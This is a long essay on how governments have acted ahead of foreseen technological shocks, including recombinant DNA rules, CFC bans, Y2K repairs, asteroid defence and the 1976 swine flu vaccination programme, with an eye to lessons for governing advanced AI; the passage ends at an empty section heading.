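# How governments have acted ahead of anticipated technological shocks, and what their methods imply for advanced AI

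## What it means for a government to act ahead

Anticipatory governance means using public decisions and institutions to deal with a foreseen harm before it occurs, or before most of it does. Governments practise it when they restrict a chemical because calculations predict it will damage the upper atmosphere, or pay programmers to fix computers before they fail. It is politically awkward because the measures immediately burden people who can object, while the benefit, if the measures work, is that the harm doesn't occur.

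Governments have acted before the worst harms they foresaw had happened. From the 1970s to the 2000s, they wrote rules for genetic engineering, began to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone, fixed software before the year 2000, started a search for dangerous asteroids and stockpiled medicines for the next influenza pandemic. How they did this, and whether democracies were at a disadvantage, are now practical questions because of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose worst foreseen harms have not happened either.

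Many people close to AI do not expect governments to act early. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recounts a conversation with the head of an AI company who thinks governments will not intervene until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident. The executive regards that as the best case. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, also judges that it will probably take a significant disruption to break the deadlock over global AI rules. Russell thinks waiting would be a serious mistake. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Singapore that the public would demand a shutdown after such an accident.

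### The sceptical view

The belief that elected governments only react is much older than AI. In *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, Ogami (2024) groups the usual explanations into four types. Politicians want benefits that voters will notice before the next election. Voters discount distant benefits, either because they are impatient or because they doubt that the government will deliver. Industries that would pay the early costs lobby against them. Finally, future people have no vote. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found direct evidence for some of this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, which shows that American voters reward a president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness.

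In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, the political philosopher Simon Caney calls governments' neglect of the long term "presentism" and points out that it also harms people alive today, who have long-term interests of their own. In a remark that appears in the Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees*, the astronomer Martin Rees says that "only an enlightened despot" could push through the measures this century needs.

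The sceptics have identified a real pressure, but it may not decide the outcome. Ogami checked the explanations against 57 empirical and experimental studies and found mixed results. Across 125 countries, ruling parties produced fewer new environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. Democracies also pass fewer climate laws in election years, yet on average they pass more of them than non-democracies do. Other studies found no election effect on carbon emissions in rich countries or on the infrastructure choices of Canadian local politicians. Members of the US House of Representatives from both parties were more likely to back environmental measures just before an election. Politicians who feel safe in their seats invest in the future more readily, as do governments that bargain routinely with employers and unions. Much of this research concerns climate, infrastructure and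 education, which are familiar subjects with organised supporters, so it is weaker evidence about a hazard that few voters have heard of.

The other half of the sceptical view, that disaster does bring action, is just as doubtful. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that moves a known problem up the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews what is known about such events. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings attract attention and seldom change policy. Single disasters tend not to lead to reform, which usually takes accumulated experience, and many of the laws that do follow only give more money to existing institutions. An AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl therefore can't be relied on to produce good regulation.

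### Terms

Scholars define anticipatory governance in several ways. One influential account, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which draws on the history of US nanotechnology policy, treats it as a capacity spread through society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, connects that condition with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government that moves too early may stifle something useful, but one that waits too long finds the technology so embedded in society and the economy that it can hardly control it.

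Officials tend to use "anticipatory governance" for a way of organising the state. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies the term to governments that build strategic foresight, the structured exploration of several possible futures, into all their decisions. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* (Heo and Seo, 2021) traces this usage to the public-management reforms of the 1990s. The term in this sense describes a capacity, which a government can have without using it. Even an excellent foresight unit is no help if ministers ignore its warnings, and a timely ban is anticipatory governance even if no foresight unit contributed to it. Decisions are therefore the most important evidence of whether states act early.

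A technological shock is a large, fast disruption that a technology causes, or that only technical preparation can prevent or limit. The second part of the definition covers asteroid strikes, which no technology causes, and pandemics, most of which begin when a virus passes from animals to people. These hazards are useful comparisons because they present ministers with much the same decision as a disruption caused by technology. Specialists report a danger that the public cannot see, and nobody can say when it will arrive. The defence takes years of technical work, and paying for it leaves less money for things voters want now. Natural hazards are easier in one respect, because no industry profits from asteroids or lobbies to protect them. A method that worked for asteroids may therefore fail against a product that earns money.

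Regime type means how democratic or autocratic a country is, as graded by a stated index. The most detailed is the Liberal Democracy Index from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, the freedoms around them, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. V-Dem also sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies.

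They also removed the United States from the liberal democracies for the first time in more than fifty years. This complicates any comparison, because the United States led or helped to lead all five programmes and was classed as a liberal democracy for nearly all of their history. The relevant classification is the one for the year of the decision. Regime type also does not correspond neatly to an interest in the future. V-Dem classifies Singapore as an autocracy, according to UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), yet Prítyi and colleagues rank its foresight system, along with democratic Finland's, among the best in the world.

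### Three degrees of early action

A government can act early to three different degrees. The most demanding is acting before any harm, when the only evidence is theory, calculation or a laboratory result. The next is acting after early signs of harm, when something measurable has gone wrong but most of the damage is still to come. The least demanding is acting after an earlier disaster of the same kind, because people who remember it need much less persuading.

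Pure examples of action before any harm are rare. *Examples of early action on risks*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes one. The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* briefly examined 20 candidates for action a decade or more ahead of a problem and found none clearly as prescient as Szilárd's. In most, people had more feedback as they worked on a solution, or began fewer years in advance. Szilárd was also a private citizen, and he asked the government only to keep his patent secret.

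### The five programmes

In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create a new pathogen. This was a moratorium, a temporary stop to an activity, voluntary or legally binding, until some condition is met. It lasted until a conference in 1975, and the US government then issued safety rules for the laboratories it funded.

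Also in 1974, two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A few countries banned most CFC sprays within several years. Countries later expanded the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, into a worldwide phase-out.

The Year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits and could therefore treat 2000 as 1900. Unlike the other four hazards, it had an exact date. The response was remediation, which means finding and repairing a known defect across many systems before it causes failures.

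Asteroid defence began as a search for near-Earth asteroids. Astronomers funded by NASA, the US space agency, have found most of those wider than a kilometre, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to change its orbit.

Pandemic preparedness consists of plans, disease surveillance and reserves of drugs, vaccines and equipment. Governments expanded it sharply in the 2000s, when the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing people in Asia. Several countries that had looked well prepared did badly when Covid-19 arrived.

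| Hazard | First warning | First government action | Countries that led | Instrument | Degree of early action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered microbes escape from a laboratory | Biologists' letter, 1973 | Advisory committees in the US and UK, 1974 | US, UK | Voluntary moratorium, then laboratory safety rules | Before any harm |
| CFCs destroy the ozone layer | Chemists' calculation, 1974 | Oregon's law against CFC sprays, 1975; US federal ban, 1978 | US, Canada, Sweden, Norway | Product bans, then phase-out by treaty | Before detected harm (spray bans); after early signs (treaty) |
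| Computers misread the year 2000 | Articles by the programmer Bob Bemer, from 1971 | Work at the US Social Security Administration, 1989 | US, UK, Canada | Remediation to a fixed deadline | After early signs |
| A large asteroid hits the Earth | Evidence that an impact killed the dinosaurs, 1980 | Congress's request for a NASA study, 1990 | US, later with European partners and Japan | Telescope search and a deflection test | Before any harm |
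| A new disease spreads worldwide | Influenza pandemic of 1918; H5N1 in people, 1997 | International influenza surveillance, 1952; large drug stockpiles from about 2005 | US, UK; East Asian states after the SARS outbreak of 2003 | Reserves, surveillance and plans | After an earlier disaster |

Two of these grades are open to argument. An object from space flattened a Siberian forest in 1908, so asteroid defence arguably also followed an earlier event, though one far smaller than the impacts NASA set out to find. Ozone falls under two grades because governments acted in stages. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway wrote that early ozone research "involved predicting damage before it was detected", a line that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes as a lesson for AI. But by the time diplomats signed the treaty, British scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica.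 The pandemic grade is firmer. Covid-19 was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, and people already knew from influenza what such a disease can do.

### What would count as success

For a programme to count against the sceptics, the state must have acted before most of the harm. It must also have made a real commitment, such as spending money or imposing a loss on firms or researchers who are able to fight back. Speeches and study groups come early but commit the state to very little. Finally, the action must have changed the outcome, which is the hardest condition to establish because an averted disaster and a false alarm look the same afterwards. Judging it requires a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened without the action. For the Year 2000 repairs, that means looking at how countries and firms that did little fared when the date changed.

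Even a clean pass in all five cases would not show how often governments succeed, because most of these programmes are remembered as successes. The exceptions are pandemic preparedness and, for some people, the Year 2000 repairs, which they remember as a waste of money. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor instead collect cases of late action, such as asbestos and mad cow disease, and examine whether anyone could have acted early enough. The later volume added 20 cases, and in many of them people suppressed or ignored the first signs of danger, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a United Nations summary. The 2001 volume also includes ozone, the standard example of foresight. Ozone can fairly be described as a case of both early and late action, because the first bans on CFC sprays came within a few years of the warning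 but the treaty took thirteen.

The agency selected its cases too, so its volumes don't provide a failure rate either. To calculate one, someone would have to list every serious warning circulating in, say, 1975 and track what happened after each, including the ones that proved wrong and that governments rightly ignored. Nobody appears to have done this. Five cases can refute the claim that early action never happens and show what it required.

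A government that acts ahead of a technological shock has four tasks, in order. First, it has to judge a warning while experts still disagree. Second, it chooses an instrument that suits the hazard, such as a pause in research, a ban, a repair campaign with a deadline, a search or a stockpile. Third, it has to keep that instrument funded through years in which nothing happens, often under leaders who did not make the original promise. Fourth, it has to check that the instrument works, which for a drug stockpile or an asteroid deflection means testing it before the emergency. A country can do one task well and the next badly, so a comparison of democracies with autocracies has to assess each task separately. The tasks also need separate assessment for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a method for judging warnings may carry over to it even where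 a particular ban or stockpile does not.

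## Deciding whether a warning justifies action

A government that receives an uncertain warning can act at once or wait until it knows more. Waiting may spare it the expense of fighting a danger that doesn't exist. If the danger is real, the delay may make the remedy less effective.

The simplest rule for whether to act at all compares the expected benefit with the cost. Action is worthwhile if

probability × loss × effectiveness > cost

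The expected benefit of acting on a warning is the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of that loss that action would prevent. Suppose scientists warn of a harm that would cost $10 billion and put its probability at 5%. If a $100 million programme would prevent half the loss, its expected benefit is 5% × $10 billion × 50%, or $250 million, which is $150 million more than it costs. The government should go ahead even though the harm probably won't happen. On these figures, any probability above 2% would justify the programme.

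That doesn't mean the government should go ahead today. Suppose a year of research would settle whether the danger is real. By waiting, the government would spend the $100 million only if the danger is real, but a programme started a year later would prevent less of the loss.

| Choice | Effectiveness | Calculation | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50% | 5% × $5 billion − $100 million | $150 million |
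| Wait a year | 30% | 5% × ($3 billion − $100 million) | $145 million |
| Wait a year | 40% | 5% × ($4 billion − $100 million) | $195 million |

Waiting removes a 95% chance of wasting $100 million, which is worth $95 million. Each percentage point of lost effectiveness costs $5 million. Waiting is therefore better if it lowers effectiveness by fewer than 19 points, which keeps it above 31%. The example overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that a year of research brings certainty and that no harm occurs in the meantime.

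Ozone shows how misleading that assumption can be. CFCs take about ten years on average to get from the factory to the stratosphere and damage ozone. The losses scientists measured in the mid-1980s therefore came from gas emitted before 1970, less than a quarter of all the CFCs emitted by the time of the measurements. *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* (Mégie, 2006) modelled a counterfactual in which countries halved CFC production in 1978 and halved it again within a decade. In that scenario, the ozone hole would not have formed, and replacing the chemicals would have cost about 13% more than it actually did with future costs discounted at 5% a year, or about 3% more at 2%. These figures exclude the benefits of avoiding the hole.

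This is a good argument against waiting for visible damage, but it relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1978 could be sure that CFCs were to blame. A few years earlier, scientists had raised a similar alarm about nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft, which by Mégie's own account turned out to be unfounded. A fair estimate of the cost of acting early would include acting on both warnings.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the precautionary principle

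The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma between moving too early and moving too late, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to steer, nobody knows its effects well enough to decide where to steer it. In the decision rule, the estimate of probability improves with time, but effectiveness falls and cost rises. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, since some of them will be wrong.

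The precautionary principle applies at the early stage, when little is known, and holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, reports that some scholars trace its modern use to German environmental policy of the 1970s. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only "serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for "cost-effective measures". It rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much to spend. Anyone who accepts the decision rule already agrees that uncertainty doesn't justify delay.

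Stronger versions shift the burden of proof to whoever makes the product. Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the US Council on Environmental Quality, argued for immediate limits on CFCs on the grounds that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty."

The main objection to the precautionary principle, pressed hardest by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precaution has risks of its own. A ban can do harm too, so a strict version of the principle would forbid the ban as well as the product. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how this problem arose with nitrites in bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that these preservatives react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, and nobody had a full substitute. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture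 lowered the permitted amount instead of banning nitrites, and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Residual nitrite eventually fell to about a fifth of its former level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out precaution. It means that the decision rule has to include any harm the remedy does. The precautionary principle is most useful, and most dangerous, when nobody will put a number on the probability, because officials can then treat "unknown" as "likely", as the US government did with influenza in 1976.

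### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the influenza there was A/Victoria, the ordinary strain that winter. But by 13 February laboratories had identified five samples as swine influenza, which resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. One of the samples came from a recruit who had died. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 13 soldiers who went to hospital or died, and estimates from blood tests that the virus infected about 230. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, puts the number as high as 500. The patients whom investigators interviewed had not been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person. Yet it never turned up outside the base, and all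 301 influenza infections that doctors confirmed in and around New Jersey that winter were A/Victoria.

In 1976, health officials worried about more than the swine flu outbreak itself. People under about 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Many specialists believed that a new strain always led to a pandemic, and some thought pandemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1979. This time there was also a chance to make vaccine before the next flu season, but it was brief. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished that year's supply. David Sencer and Donald Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if manufacturers now slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, production could not resume for several months. Sencer directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time, and Millar was a senior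 colleague.

Sencer's advisory committee met on 10 March. Its members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that most of them had privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but none of them said so at the meeting. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to inoculate everybody and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer then wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommending that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and inoculate everyone. He presented this as a "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, though most of the committee had thought a pandemic unlikely.

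The government chose to go ahead with the programme without seeing the estimates on which the choice depended. Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that the 1968 influenza pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. At a 2% probability, the expected loss from another pandemic of that size was $78 million, so a programme costing $135 million could not have paid for itself even with a perfect vaccine. At 20%, the expected loss was $780 million, and a vaccine that prevented a fifth of it would have been worth buying. A repeat of 1918 would have justified the programme at much lower odds, but most of the committee thought the virus would be milder than that. A government with these estimates could reasonably have chosen either course.

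Yet President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, less than six weeks after the laboratories had identified the virus, and Congress approved the $135 million with little debate. Fear of blame pushed the government to act early, even in an election year, when the sceptics would expect politicians to avoid spending on a harm that might never come. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no administration could tell voters after a pandemic that it had thought a chance of 2% or 5% too small to act on. The memory of 1918 probably helped too, as Mathews's staff had swapped stories about it when they first heard the news.

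The programme soon ran into trouble. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Field trials showed that one dose did not protect children. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government accepted liability for injuries, and injections began only on 1 October. Even so, clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, about a fifth of the population. Sencer and Millar give the total as 45 million.

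Then doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill, among vaccinated people. By mid-December CDC knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disorder appeared to be more common among the vaccinated. Of 60 vaccinated patients in an early CDC report, 48 had fallen ill between 8 and 28 days after the injection. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never restarted mass vaccination. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) describes a nationwide search that found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently had the swine flu vaccine. Some of those 532 would have fallen ill anyway. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly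 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death for every two million people vaccinated, or a little over 20 in all.

The pandemic never came, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, the government paid $83 million in compensation, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

### Separating preparation from use

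Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar, who were among those responsible, still defended the decision. They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, though they concede that starting vaccination based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone is open to serious question. They also point out, correctly, that the risk of Guillain-Barré would have looked trivial if the virus had been spreading, but that is the best reason for holding back the injections until it was.

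Neustadt and Fineberg's central lesson, set out in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, is that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions. The egg supply set a deadline only for making it. They argue that officials should have publicly written down the assumptions behind each decision and the evidence that would make them change course. They suggest a second outbreak of a given size as the trigger for mass vaccination. A trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that starts a specified action when it is met. Officials did reconsider the programme in June and July, but they had no written assumptions to check the news against. Ford's advisers could tell him only that a pandemic remained possible and that its probability was unknown.

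The decision rule shows why splitting a programme can be valuable. In the $10 billion example, suppose preparation costs $20 million and the government spends the other $80 million only if the danger proves real. If preparing now keeps effectiveness at 50%, the expected net benefit is 5% × ($5 billion − $80 million) − $20 million, or $226 million. This is better than either acting fully at once or waiting without preparing. Splitting remains better than acting fully at once until its effectiveness drops below about 35%.

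In 1976 the split would have saved little money, because $100 million of Sencer's estimate was for the vaccine itself. It would, however, have prevented tens of millions of unnecessary injections and the injuries and lawsuits that followed. Sencer's staff clearly saw the risk of waiting. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, and in that time influenza could spread across a city and be carried elsewhere by air travellers. Some state officials who doubted the programme later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months, but that might have been too slow. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had advised both CDC and Ford, still defended immediate vaccination over stockpiling in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that waiting for a trigger means some deaths, because no laboratory could predict how deadly a strain would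 be. They write that "some people have to die" before anyone can know that a pandemic like that of 1918 has returned.

Triggers suit hazards whose first signs appear some time before their worst harm. Astronomers now use agreed thresholds for asteroid warnings, and AI developers have begun to write their own triggers.

### How common are false alarms?

Swine flu is the standard example of precaution gone wrong, so it matters whether it was typical. For the 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency asked industry for similar cases and received none that it considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and judged only four of them to be genuine false alarms.

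To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve regulation, and later science had to show with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met this test: swine flu; the US warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people; the long American reluctance to approve the irradiation of food; and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that came back much weaker than officials feared. Of the rest, Hansen and Tickner classed 28 as real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer, which some critics still listed as a false alarm in 1994. They classed another 32 as undecided. In 11 cases no government had regulated anything, seven cases rested on too narrow a definition of the risk, and six were trade-offs between one risk and another.

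Hansen and Tickner's evidence supports the claim that critics of regulation often cry "false alarm" without good grounds, but it doesn't establish their broader conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by such critics, so they are a sample of complaints. The share that proved to be real false alarms, four in 88, therefore doesn't measure how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary, which would require a sample of the rules themselves.

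The definition also makes it hard to judge a warning false. Harmlessness is so difficult to prove that, according to Hansen and Tickner, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. Of the 32 cases they rated either real or false, four were false. These ratings cover only whether a risk existed. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged some high-altitude forests, although most forests showed no known harm, and the rating leaves open whether the controls were worth their cost. A real warning can also include false claims, as the Year 2000 warnings did when they forecast widespread chip failures.

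Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also wrote for a publication with a position in the dispute. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the same volume, attributes opposition to the principle to vested interests and to scientists who demand too much proof.

A low rate of false alarms would not be a sign of good judgement anyway, because a government that acts only on warnings that prove correct is probably ignoring many that it should heed. If a government received twenty independent warnings like the one in the $10 billion example and acted on all of them, it would spend $2 billion and could expect nineteen to come to nothing. Acting on the other one would save $5 billion.

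This arithmetic leaves out trust. The nineteen failures happen in public, and each may make people less willing to cooperate the next time. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that before 1976 CDC was almost the last federal agency that journalists considered above suspicion, and that swine flu had ended this. Sencer's staff had foreseen the accusation of crying wolf. But as far as Neustadt and Fineberg could discover, neither he nor his superiors had considered the possible damage to the agency's reputation, even though most of their advisers privately expected the outcome most likely to cause it, a vaccination campaign with no pandemic.

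## Pausing research until rules exist: recombinant DNA

A moratorium gives people time to study a danger before they expose themselves to it. It works only if everyone who could continue the research stops, either by agreement or because they are forced to. Biologists working with recombinant DNA stopped by agreement in 1974, and when they resumed under new rules, the US government used its research grants to enforce them.

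To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut the DNA of different organisms with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut it at particular sequences. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, discovered that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Biologists could then splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide, and put it into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacteria would copy the gene as they multiplied, and might also make the protein it codes for. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces this idea to a 1969 proposal by another Stanford student, Peter Lobban, who wanted bacteria to produce human hormones.

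Some biologists feared that such bacteria could cause disease if they escaped. Mertz and her supervisor, Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg to object that the bacteria might carry a cancer gene into people's intestines. Berg consulted colleagues and shelved that part of the experiment. Other scientists worried about bacteria that resisted antibiotics or made toxins. Nobody had yet been harmed, and some evidence was reassuring. Early polio vaccines had accidentally contained SV40, but the several million people who received them showed no change in cancer rates, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

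### From a letter to a moratorium

Milder restraint had already failed. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, wanted other laboratories to promise to take precautions before he sent them his hybrid viruses. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, listed ways to force him to hand them over. NIH later adopted Lewis's idea, but Fredrickson, who became its director in 1975, writes that some researchers signed the agreement and then broke it.

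In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he could join plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the dangers. The next morning, participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the problem, and to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

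The committee's report of July 1974 asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory body and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who stopped work knew roughly when they would learn whether they could resume.

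The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls this the first moratorium that scientists in any discipline had voluntarily adopted in a new field. Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) reports that some scientists objected but all complied. The moratorium lasted seven months, and few laboratories could do the work. Their leaders knew one another and reviewed one another's papers and grant applications, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have risked their career.

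### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Some 90 were American and the others came from twelve countries. Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants knew much more about DNA than about infection. When one panel proposed elaborate restrictions, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without the panel's restrictions. On the third evening, lawyers described the liability that laboratories could face after an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the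 rules. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning the participants agreed that most work should resume with safeguards. They then approved the whole statement by a show of hands, with four or five against. One opponent, Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, protested that he had not seen the final wording.

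### Matching containment to risk

The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in June 1975, starts from the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It describes four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
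| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severely dangerous organism | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids that can grow only in the laboratory |

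The statement ruled out some experiments even at the highest level of containment. Researchers were not to clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Physical containment keeps organisms inside the building. Biological containment, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting, makes sure that those that get out die. The combination is powerful because the two probabilities multiply. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If the building lets out one in a million, and one in 100 million of those can survive, the expected number of survivors is

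1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01

or one survivor for every hundred litres. The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently and that somebody has measured the survival rate correctly, which is why the statement told scientists to test their weakened bacteria rigorously before relying on them.

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, and NIH published full guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Stronger containment of one kind could make up for weaker containment of the other. Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Roy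 Curtiss, a microbiologist who had publicly pledged in 1974 to stop his experiments, built a strain of *E. coli* that met the EK2 standard. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile killed it.

### Enforcing the rules and relaxing them

NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, since it had no power to fine or prosecute anyone. It paid for so much of the field that few university biologists could ignore the rules. According to *Pathogen Security*, the rules covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received federal money for such work. Companies without NIH grants complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

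The system came under strain once there was money to be made. Yi points to a breach of the rules in San Francisco, where researchers racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The rules also affected competitors unequally. A Harvard team copying the gene from human tissue needed P4 containment and had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory. Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, assembled the gene from chemicals, which required much less containment, and won the race in 1978.

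Relaxing the rules was difficult because the experiments that could show whether the restrictions were necessary were often restricted themselves. NIH scientists were able to run one such experiment in a high-containment (P4) laboratory. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that laboratories used, was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. In the same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria usually cannot make protein from these genes.

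NIH first substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how it then exempted some types of experiment from review and passed much of the administration to others. The Asilomar statement had called for stricter protection at the beginning and regular reassessment. But nobody had agreed in 1975 which results would justify which relaxations, so each change had to be negotiated anew, with much of the evidence coming from the people who wanted looser rules.

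### Other democratic responses

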